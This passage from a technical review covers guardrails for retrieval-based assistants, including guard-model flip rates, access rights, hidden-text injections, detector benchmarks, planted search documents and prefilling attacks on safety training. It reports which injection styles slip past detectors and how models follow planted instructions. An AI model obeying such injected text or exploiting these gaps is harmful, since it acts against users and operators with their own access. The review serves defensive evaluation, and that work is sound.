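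A longer policy does not always help. Waibl and colleagues tested four general models on the same 1,400 queries with three prompts: a short request to label the query, a longer policy without categories, and the longer policy with the dataset's 11 categories. GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with the short request, 86.1% with the policy, and 89.8% with the policy and categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 74.5% with the short request to 84.5% with either version of the policy. The researchers suspect that long prompts lead some models to invent edge cases, though they did not test this. A detailed policy presumably matters more on borderline queries, which their dataset lacks.

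### Guard models in late 2026

Until recently, operators mostly had to choose between a fast classifier with fixed categories and a slow model that could follow their own rules. Several models released in 2026 apply a custom policy quickly by producing only a score, without written reasoning. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call them "decision models" in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

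Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes how one of the new classifiers works. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text reveals an individual's pay. The model computes its logits for the next token, and the system ignores all of them except those for "yes" and "no":

$$s = \frac{e^{u_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{u_{\text{yes}}}+e^{u_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score $s$ is 0.82, and the operator decides what to do with texts that score that high. Since the verdict takes a single token, a model of 3 billion parameters can produce it quickly on one graphics card. To teach Shieldstral to follow unfamiliar policies, Mistral wrote sets of policies that are easy to confuse and had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but complied with a similar one. Applying the pay rule requires the same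 kind of distinction, between a pay band and one person's salary.

| Model | Released | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Fixed categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with the categories violated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | The operator's text | A verdict with written reasoning |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | The operator's question | A score from 0 to 1 |
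| PolicyLM-1.7B (Musubi) | October 2026 | The operator's text | A score for each of several categories |
| CoPE-B-S1 (Zentropi) | October 2026 | The operator's text | Decisions on many policy questions |

PolicyLM and CoPE-B-S1 can evaluate many questions in one pass. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports that a pass costs roughly the same however many questions the operator asks, apart from the longer prompt. That could remove the main expense of checking rules separately. But the three models from August and October appeared after Zhang and colleagues published their test in June, so the test provides no evidence of how these models handle rules that interact. A score alone also gives a reviewer no explanation to read when an employee asks why the assistant refused. Some developers offer classification both with and without reasoning. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety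 Reasoning 4B* (2026) has a setting that turns reasoning on.

Ponak and colleagues suggest choosing a model by its accuracy on the operator's own policy, its cost at the expected volume, its speed, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. They also discuss using two models in sequence, as OpenAI does internally for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small classifier picks out the relevant texts, and the reasoning model examines only those.

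In the invented test from the first section, the check flagged 125 of 1,000 queries. A reasoning model that reviewed only those queries would run 125 times instead of 1,000 and could clear some of the 45 false alarms, but it could not catch the 20 harmful queries that the check missed. The check therefore needs a low threshold, even though this sends more harmless queries to the reasoning model.

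### Flip rate: what happens when the check includes documents

All these classifiers evaluate whatever text the system passes to them, which in a retrieval system can depend on where the guardrail runs. A guardrail that runs before retrieval receives Alice's question, while one that runs just before the model may receive the finished prompt, in which her question follows five passages from the collection. Her question is equally harmless or harmful in both cases, so the result should be the same.

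She and colleagues measured how often it is not. For a classifier $g$ and a set of queries $Q$, they define the flip rate as

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{\left|\{x \in Q : g(x) \neq g(x_{\mathrm{RAG}})\}\right|}{|Q|}$$

where $x$ is the query alone and $x_{\mathrm{RAG}}$ is the same query with its retrieved documents. For a check on answers, they compare $g(x,y)$ with $g(x_{\mathrm{RAG}},y)$, keeping the answer $y$ the same. The flip rate measures consistency, so nobody has to label the queries first. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a flip that corrects a mistake from one that undoes a correct verdict. That takes labels.

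The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing datasets and used a keyword retriever to find five English Wikipedia passages for each. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two sizes of the ordinary gpt-oss model, not the safeguard version trained to apply policies. The gpt-oss models ran at low reasoning effort with Llama Guard's template. For the answer checks, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers from the retrieved passages.

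| | Query check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Range of flip rates | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of flips that undid a correct verdict | 72% | 64% |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable query check. Adding documents to its input changed its verdict on 24% of harmful queries, and about 90% of those changes were from correct to incorrect. For every 1,000 harmful queries, that means about 216 new misses and 24 new catches, a net increase of about 192 misses.

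The share of harmful queries that the five classifiers missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise, and the other four had an average flip rate of about 7.6%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any one product.

The 64% for answer checks is less certain because nobody had labelled the answers. The researchers read 150 flips themselves, 30 for each classifier. The share that undid a correct verdict ranged from 80% for Llama Guard 4 to 33% for Llama Guard 3, whose flips were mostly corrections. These percentages are rough, since each is based on only 30 cases.

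A classifier's stability on queries did not predict its stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest flip rate of the three Llama Guards when judging answers. The smaller gpt-oss was the second most stable classifier on queries but the least stable on answers, where it reversed about 15% of its verdicts. Flip rates also depended on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in the smaller gpt-oss. An operator who replaces the language model should therefore retest the classifier that checks its answers, even if that classifier has not changed.

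### Number, relevance and source of the documents

One document is enough to cause much of the instability. When She and colleagues varied the number of documents from one to ten, flip rates usually rose only slightly. The smaller gpt-oss's flip rate when judging answers rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight, while the other classifiers' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. Llama Guard 4's query check was the most sensitive to the number of documents.

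Adding documents changed the direction of the flips more than their frequency. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on harmful queries that undid a correct verdict rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50.4% to 75.1%. An operator who looked only at flip rates could miss that these classifiers' flips corrected almost as many verdicts as they spoiled with one document, but mostly introduced errors with ten.

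Relevance had a modest effect that varied by model. When five random passages replaced the relevant ones, the query checks of Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models flipped less often, but those of Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and those of Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. On answer checks, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every classifier except the larger gpt-oss. Irrelevant text still causes errors in guard models, whereas the models that write answers became safer than their baseline when the documents were irrelevant.

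The researchers repeated the test with Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings. Flip rates fell for all five query checks and four of the five answer checks, but many flips remained and the overall pattern was similar. The researchers retrieved text only from Wikipedia, whose neutral, factual tone may affect the results. Company emails or forum posts could move verdicts by a different amount or in the other direction.

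### The bias toward "safe"

To test whether documents change classifiers' verdicts erratically or in one direction, She and colleagues ran the query checks on 1,569 harmless queries from two datasets of questions that only look dangerous, which developers use to measure over-refusal. The flip rate averaged about 14%. Of these flips, 33% undid a correct verdict and the rest removed false alarms. For harmful queries, 72% of flips undid a correct verdict.

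For both harmful and harmless queries, most flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", which is a mistake for harmful queries and a correction for harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may associate encyclopedic prose with safe content, or that the extra complexity may make them uncertain and they may default to "safe" when uncertain. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

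For query checks, then, adding documents works somewhat like raising the threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses, but it is a bad way to get that result. An operator who raises the threshold knows that only the verdicts on queries scoring just above the old value will change. When documents are added, the changes depend on what the retriever returns, and a third of the changed verdicts on harmless queries are new false alarms.

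The bias is weaker, or absent, in answer checks. The researchers read 200 flips, the 150 already described and 50 from answers to harmless queries. Of the 200, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". Among the 50 from harmless queries, 62% changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Documents seem to make verdicts on answers less reliable in both directions.

### Why more reasoning and a revised prompt helped little

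In Zhang and colleagues' test, setting GPT-5.5 to reason as much as possible helped with rules that interact. Longer reasoning might also help a model separate the question from the passages around it. In a test by She and colleagues, switching gpt-oss from low to high reasoning effort reduced the larger model's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on answers. A smaller share of its query flips were for the worse, but it still missed more harmful queries with documents than without.

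The smaller gpt-oss did not complete around 20% of the test cases because it used up its token allowance while reasoning and never gave a verdict. For this reason, OpenAI advises operators to set a high output limit for gpt-oss-safeguard, or ideally no limit. Any system with a reasoning guardrail also needs a rule for handling text that receives no verdict. Passing all such text could let violations through, and blocking it all would cause many over-refusals.

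The second remedy was a prompt telling the classifier that the message might contain retrieved documents, and that it should ignore them and judge only the user's request. This lowered the flip rate of three of the five query checks and all five answer checks. But for four of the five query checks, a larger share of the remaining flips undid correct verdicts. The flip rate can fall without any reduction in these harmful flips. For example, if the total drops from ten to eight but seven flips still undo correct verdicts, the classifier is more consistent but loses as many correct verdicts as before.

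The effect was probably small because the documents were still in the model's input. They arrived in the same message as the question, and the instruction to ignore them was just more text for the model to process.

### What a designer can do instead

The surest remedy is to check the query without the documents. The application has the query before it retrieves anything, so it can send the guardrail that text alone. The verdict then cannot depend on what the retriever returns. This also takes less compute, since five passages in this study added at least 5,000 characters to each check. Operators mainly need to watch for guardrail products that sit between the application and the language model, because these may receive only the finished prompt.

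To catch harm that is visible only in the documents, the system should judge the retrieved text separately, using a policy written for documents and, where planted instructions are a danger, a detector for them. The two labels in OpenAI's spam policy suggest using one check for what a passage contains and another for what the user wants.

The safety check on answers can likewise run without the documents, while a model such as IBM's Granite Guardian separately checks whether the documents support the answer (groundedness). If the operator keeps the two results separate, a well-supported answer can't pass the safety check merely because its sources look respectable.

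Some operators will still want a safety classifier to see the documents, for instance because a query uses a project name that only the company's files explain. They can check the query twice, with and without documents, and act if either check flags it. In the Llama Guard 4 example, this avoids the 216 new misses and keeps the 24 corrections. It takes two calls and produces more false alarms. Going by the averages for harmless queries, the second check would wrongly flag about 46 more per 1,000, though the rate should be lower for ordinary queries than for the tested ones, which were picked for looking dangerous. She et al. did not test this combination, but the effect on misses follows from their definition of a flip.

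Operators can easily measure the flip rate on their own systems by running the classifier twice on a sample of their queries. At a typical rate of 11%, 1,000 queries would produce about 110 flips, few enough for one person to read and sort into corrections and losses. This check is especially useful for newer guard models, because the study covered none released in 2026 and Mistral says it is still working on robustness on longer documents. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since one that labelled every text "safe" would never flip.

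## Screening retrieved documents before the model reads them

If the query check doesn't cover the retrieved documents, they need to be screened separately. The system first excludes files the user isn't allowed to open. It then cleans the remaining text, runs an injection detector on each document, and drops, withholds or marks whatever the detector flags. Access rules and cleaning come first because they take little compute and give the same result every time, whereas a detector makes mistakes at a rate the operator has to measure.

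### Enforcing access rights

Alice's question about her leave needs her own personnel file and nobody else's. The simplest way to guarantee this is to restrict the collection before the search. If $\mathcal{D}_u$ is the set of documents that user $u$ may open, the retriever computes

$$R(q,\mathcal{D}_u)=\mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i)) : D_i\in\mathcal{D}_u\}\right)$$

and Tom's payslip cannot reach her prompt, however well it matches her question. Filtering after the search also keeps the payslip out, but if four of the top five passages come from files she may not open, the model has to answer from the one that is left.

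A permission check at retrieval is an ordinary lookup with a yes-or-no answer, and it keeps restricted documents out of the prompt, so they cannot leak from it. Some operators might prefer to retrieve everything and tell the model in the prompt not to reveal other people's pay. Confidentiality would then depend on how the model's output is randomly sampled, and an instruction planted in a document could conflict with the operator's. The model also could not check a user's claim to be a manager.

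John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, shows users only material they already have permission to view. But those permissions are often too broad, because employees share sites with the whole company and access groups go unreviewed for years. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a firm that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems relied on the effort of finding files to deter curious staff. A retriever removes that effort, so a salary file that anyone could open but few would have found can turn up in answer to a routine question. Operators therefore need to review permissions before they turn on the retriever.

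Companies can label items "confidential" and set a rule that keeps the assistant from using them. In early 2026 this safeguard failed in Copilot Chat. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft said a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes the same fault, which Microsoft later said it had addressed. Access rights still worked, and the emails were in users' own folders, so the fault did not by itself expose one employee's mail to another.

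Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a label has no effect unless a rule checks for it. Even with a rule in place, a file's title or a citation can reveal sensitive information. An operator can test for both problems by placing a labelled file in every location the retriever searches and asking the system about it.

Access rights do not stop an outsider whose text reaches the prompt, because an assistant that follows a planted instruction does so with the user's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security had discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that bypassed the protections reserving each user's files for that user. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected customers.

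This is a reason to filter documents by source as well as by reader. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a setting that lets administrators keep external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot uses. The setting is off by default, and a company that turns it on loses answers based on those emails.

### Removing hidden text

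A web page contains text that visitors never see, including comments in its code and descriptions of images. A person would not notice an instruction there, but a language model that receives the code processes the instruction like any other text. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites Khodayari and colleagues, who scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the instructions were in parts of the code that browsers do not display.

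Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the markup but keeps the visible text. Normalising replaces variant forms of a character with the standard one and deletes invisible characters. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested both on 6,200 pages in the style of social media. The figures below are the percentage of queries for which the model followed a planted instruction.

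| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Sanitised | Normalised | Both, plus a citation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text placed off-screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

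Sanitising and normalising each work on particular hiding places and do almost nothing elsewhere, so a system needs both. Neither had much effect on screen-reader labels. The last column combines cleaning with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, so it overstates the effect of cleaning. Taking the better cleaning method in each row gives an average of about 10%, so the citation rule probably accounts for much of the further drop to 4.7%.

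Cleaning cannot remove a visible instruction without also removing legitimate text. About half of the pages had visible variants, and 49% of the attacks that still succeeded with the defences in place were ordinary sentences in the body text.

The drawbacks were small. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalising added 5 milliseconds. Together they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

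Every configuration, including the one without cleaning, used a prompt with a warning not to follow instructions in the documents. The models still followed them for about a quarter of the queries, so a warning in the prompt is a poor substitute for screening.

The retriever, the detector and the model should all use the same cleaned text. If the detector examines a cleaned page but the model receives the original, any hidden text reaches the model unchecked.

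### Testing detectors on realistic text

An injection detector is a classifier, often small, trained to recognise text containing instructions aimed at the model. Operators tend to choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether such scores predict how fifteen detectors perform on the text received by agents, which are language models that call tools such as a calendar or a search engine. A retrieved document is one kind of tool output.

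The test needed outputs whose labels were certain. AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated workplaces for agents, come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks present, so every output was known to be harmless. Liu then planted an attack, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines, so searching for the attack's wording would have missed cases. A third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

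Liu set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%, then compared detection rates. A low false-positive rate matters because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones in use, and each false alarm removes content the user may need. PIGuard, one of the detectors, gave its top score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. At its standard threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, enough to disrupt 59.8% of the tasks.

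| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged at standard threshold (%) | AgentDojo injections caught (%) | τ-bench injections caught (%) | BIPIA injections caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
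| PIGuard | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |

The last three columns all use the 1% threshold. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the detectors in the same order, was 0.01 between these two benchmarks, so a detector that beat another on BIPIA was about as likely to do worse as better on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the correlation was 0.28 for detection rates and 0.67 for false-positive rates. An operator can therefore learn more from a detector's published false-positive rate on similar text than from its published detection rate.

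### What the training data explained

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA set aside for training, but none from the test half. Training on the first half is normal practice, and the main results used only the test half. However, both halves came from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of email and table, so PIGuard's 95.1% score is on material similar to its training data.

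PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect the attack within unfamiliar text. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the injection datasets used to train it.

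Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs. The comparison within PIGuard is good evidence that wording alone does not transfer. The claim about form has weaker support, because only two detectors had enough published data to audit and Liu's search could find only exact copies.

The top rows of the table may be too encouraging for a system that searches documents. A company's emails look more like those in BIPIA than like AgentDojo's structured records, and Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA. Sheltron was the best detector apart from PIGuard, with 57.2%. The hardest injections to detect were those that divert the model to an unrelated harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and no other detector caught more than 39%.

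Format causes some of the false alarms. When Liu stripped markup from the description pages of software projects, PIGuard flagged 5.6% of them instead of 24.6%. Removing field names from AgentDojo's records reduced PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its detection rate almost unchanged. Such cleaning helps a system that keeps the standard threshold, but it doesn't make a badly matched detector good, since PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at the 1% threshold.

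### Injections from live websites

Researchers wrote the attacks in all three benchmarks, so these may differ from attacks on real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live site that a browser agent had visited. Pairing matters because a detector must distinguish injections from the legitimate instructions common on ordinary pages, such as how to fill in a form. A detector trained on unrelated good and bad pages may instead learn differences in topic or layout.

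The researchers used the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters. In addition to the usual penalty for a wrong label, the training applies

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,m-f(x^+)+f(x^-)}\right)$$

where $f$ is the detector's logit, $x^+$ the attacked page, $x^-$ its clean twin and $m$ the desired gap between them. The penalty is close to zero when the attacked page scores far above its twin and grows as the gap closes. The topic and layout are the same on both sides, so only the injection can widen the gap.

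On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 98% of injections and flagged 1.4% of clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, caught about 97% but flagged 14.3% of clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate rose to 7.4% on pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format, and this rate is more relevant to a retrieval system that stores plain text. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the large models.

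BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on the same benchmark it is tested on here, which gives it the advantage PIGuard had on BIPIA. Chen and colleagues considered a page for the benchmark only if an existing classifier flagged it or it contained one of 25 suspicious patterns, and three language models then voted on each candidate. The benchmark is therefore likely to lack injections that current detectors overlook, which limits what any detector's score can prove.

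The study also provides evidence for running detection as a separate step, since a model can follow an attack while answering a question even if it recognises that attack when detection is its only task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page in a separate detection test.

### Detectors that also read the query

Whether an instruction in a document is suspicious can depend on the question. A sentence about deleting files belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news story. Rai trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to classify the query and retrieved text together as safe, suspicious or malicious. On 659 test cases, it caught 99.4% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. A public detector from ProtectAI, which received only the retrieved text, caught 88.8% with a false-positive rate of 7.0%.

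Rai's detector keeps most of this advantage without the query. When Rai blanked out the query, the detector still caught 98.7% of the attacks, and its false-positive rate rose only to 3.8%. Rai also tested 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one text and malicious in the other. Rai's detector labelled both halves correctly in 75.0% of the pairs, compared with 54.2% for ProtectAI's. But the surrounding text also differed between the halves, so a detector could tell them apart without the query. Rai's detector had also been trained on examples from the same generator as the test.

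Liu found that adding the user's request to Sheltron's input, a use its developer does not document, lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%. General-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, used as judges and given both the request and the tool output, caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, still fewer than the best dedicated detectors. The request seems to help mainly with the few documents whose text is ambiguous by itself.

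Rai's detector took 293 to 404 milliseconds for a single check because it writes out its reasoning before the label. It also caught only 0.7% of 300 passages that contained invented facts but no instructions. Such passages need other defences, such as decoding methods that limit how much one document can influence the answer.

### How many manipulated documents reach the model

Many attack studies place the manipulated document directly in the prompt. In a working system, the search first has to retrieve the document, and the manipulation may make it a worse match for the query. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven attacks that try to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. The retriever passed ten products to a reranker, which passed five to a language model that recommended three.

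The table averages the results for two retrievers and groups the attacks into three families. All figures are percentages and refer to products that ranked tenth before the manipulation.

| Attack family | Recommended when the test skips retrieval | Retrieved in the top ten | Passed to the model | Recommended in the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 43.5 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
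| LLM-driven prompt optimisation | 53.8 | 91.8 | 57.3 | 46.8 |
| Gradient-based | 1.8 | 74.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

On average, about 80% of the manipulated documents survived retrieval. Tests that skipped retrieval overstated the success of instruction override by a factor of three, but retrieval gave little protection against LLM-driven attacks, which still succeeded almost half the time. One of these attacks did slightly better with retrieval than without it, so operators can't rely on the retriever to filter out manipulated documents. The experiment used a single small model, Qwen3-8B, for both reranking and recommending, and tested only product descriptions, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

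Yin and colleagues then tested guards on the same attacks. The standard version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms and caught most instruction overrides, but it caught almost none of the LLM-driven attacks, which were the most likely to succeed. Llama Guard 4 performed poorly against nearly all the attacks, which is less surprising because it classifies harmful content rather than detecting injections.

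A version of Prompt Guard that the researchers trained on attacks against 104 queries did far better. With equal numbers of manipulated and clean documents, it caught about 97% of the attacks, and about 3% of its flags were false. With roughly nine clean documents for each manipulated one, 29% of its flags were false. If a guard catches a share $t$ of bad documents and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the false share of its flags at this ratio is

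$$\frac{9f}{9f+t}$$

The balanced test implies $t \approx 0.97$ and $f \approx 0.028$. With these values, the formula gives about 21%. The researchers attribute the rise to the ratio, but the remaining gap suggests that the guard also flagged clean documents more often in this test, at a rate closer to 4%.

The training and test sets had different queries but the same attack methods. The high detection rate is good evidence that a little training can teach a guard to recognise known attacks, but it does not show how well the guard would handle new attack methods.

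### Drop, quarantine or mark

The system can drop a flagged document and take the next one in the ranking, which suits a search with plenty of alternatives. If the document may be the only copy of a policy, the system can instead quarantine it until someone has reviewed it. Or it can pass the document to the model marked as untrusted. Marking loses no information, but it works only if the model heeds the mark, and the models that Guo and Wei tested often ignored a similar warning. An operator might therefore mark documents with borderline scores and withhold those with high ones.

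*SearchInject*, by Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), combines quarantine with replacement. It gives each candidate a risk score

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4 ar+\beta_5 ir)}}$$

where $r$ is the document's relevance to the query, $a$ measures signs that someone has manipulated the page to rank higher, $i$ measures how much it reads like an instruction, and training sets $b$ and the $\beta$ weights. The products $ar$ and $ir$ let the other two signals count differently for highly relevant pages. The system goes down a ranking of 100 documents, skips any that score above the threshold, and stops when it has ten.

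The test used 300 queries about scientific claims, with four planted pages for each. With a keyword retriever, 94.1% of the planted pages entered the top ten without the defence and 15.8% with it. Across three retrievers, the defence cut the share of planted pages in the top ten by 83.2% to 83.7%, with almost no loss of ranking quality for clean documents. Screening for instructions alone admitted 41.7% of the planted pages on average. Screening for ranking manipulation alone admitted 14.4%, but it badly damaged the ranking of clean documents. The researchers did not test whether the two product terms contribute anything.

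Zhou and colleagues set the threshold to quarantine at most 0.5% of clean documents in a calibration sample. On new queries it quarantined slightly more, 0.59% to 0.65%, so a threshold chosen on one sample does not guarantee the same rate on another. All four ways of building the planted pages had already appeared during development, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the defence.

In a follow-up with 104 planted pages, the defence removed 83 from the prompt. The experiment could not measure whether this prevented any successful attacks, because neither of the two small models tested was confirmed to have followed a planted instruction even without the defence.

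### How false alarms add up

A system that checks every retrieved document has several chances to make a mistake on each answer. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless documents and the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one of $k$ harmless documents is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, screening wrongly flags at least one document in $1-0.99^5 = 4.9\%$ of answers with five documents and $1-0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$ of answers with ten. The other rows below apply the same formula to the false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues measured on Markdown pages. All figures are percentages.

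| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Answers losing at least one of five | Answers losing at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector at 1% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 7.4 | 31.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.1 | 55.9 | 80.5 |

One odd format can set off several alarms at once, so errors are not fully independent. The formula is still accurate at low rates. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, and tasks had about 3.5 outputs each. The formula therefore predicts an alarm in 3.1% of tasks, which is what Liu measured. For PIGuard, it predicts about 70%, but the measured rate was 59.8%.

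Losing a document matters less in question answering than in Liu's tests, where one blocked output could stop a whole task. Alice won't notice the loss if the other four passages contain the same rule about half-days, but the assistant can't answer if the flagged passage was the only one with her leave balance. To wrongly block a document in only 1% of answers that draw on ten documents, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per document.

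The ratio of one bad document to nine clean ones applies to a query under attack, and most queries are not attacked. In the scan that Rai cites, about one web address in 100,000 had a planted instruction. Among a million such pages, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 8 of the 10 bad pages and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. No operator could have people review that many flags, so automatic replacement has to handle most of them, leaving human review for sensitive collections or sources that repeatedly trigger alarms.

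### Detection or separation

Detectors are popular largely because they are easy to add. An operator can put one between the retriever and the model without changing either, and a small one needs little compute. A detector also acts on the text itself, which matters when the answer has to draw on that text. However, it has to recognise each attack. Liu found that every detector tested missed whole classes of injection outside its training data. These tests used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a known detector would do better.

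The alternative is to design the system so that untrusted text can't influence certain decisions, whether or not anything recognises it as an attack. Liu cites CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues that keeps untrusted data away from the component that plans actions. In Alice's case, a planner would receive only her question and decide to look up her file and the leave policy. The retrieved passages could inform the answer but could not add a step, such as emailing her file to someone else.

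A planner protected in this way never receives the documents, so it can't use them to choose a better second search, which is the main benefit of agent-based retrieval. This protection also doesn't cover the content of the answer. A false page about half-days would still mislead Alice, and the recruiter's assistant from the first section can't score a CV without processing the text in which the candidate hid an instruction.

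The choice depends on what the system can do besides answer questions. If an assistant only answers questions from documents, separation protects few decisions, so cleaning and a well-matched detector provide most of the defense. If the assistant can also send messages or change records, a single missed injection can cause lasting damage. Liu recommends combining detectors with separation and warns against replacing separation with detectors.

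## Decoding methods that steer a model away from harmful answers

Screening documents leaves much of the problem unsolved because a model can give a harmful answer after receiving harmless text, as An and colleagues found. Whoever runs the model can also intervene while it generates text, by changing the probabilities of the next token or deleting tokens it has already produced.

### Why the first few tokens matter

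Chat models usually refuse in their opening words, with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, describe research by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training relies mainly on these first few tokens, a weakness known as shallow safety alignment. If an answer starts differently, the model tends to go on to supply the harmful content, because each token depends on the ones before it.

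Researchers measure the weakness by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B ordinary safety training. The model then answered 5.2% of 1,033 harmful prompts unsafely, and the rate was 85.0% with prefilled openings.

Some providers don't let users write part of the answer, but retrieved documents can also change how the answer opens, as on-topic pages did in Nawal and colleagues' experiment.

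A model's tendency to refuse exists before it writes anything. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven models at the last token of the prompt. More than 99% of the time, the classifier ranked a prompt that the model went on to refuse above one that the model answered. The wording of refusals is also very uniform. On one benchmark, 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I".

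Safety training protects the opening of an answer much more than the rest. Decoding methods can make a refusal more likely at the opening, where a small change in probabilities decides the course of the whole answer, or they can keep steering the model after the opening, where it has less protection.

### Mixing in a second model's probabilities

SafeDecoding, published in 2024, takes the first approach. Its developers fine-tune a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and then run this expert copy alongside the original. At step $n$ each model ranks the possible next tokens. If $\mathcal{V}_n(k)$ and $\mathcal{V}'_n(k)$ are the top $k$ tokens of the original and the expert, the system raises $k$ until the two lists share at least $c$ tokens:

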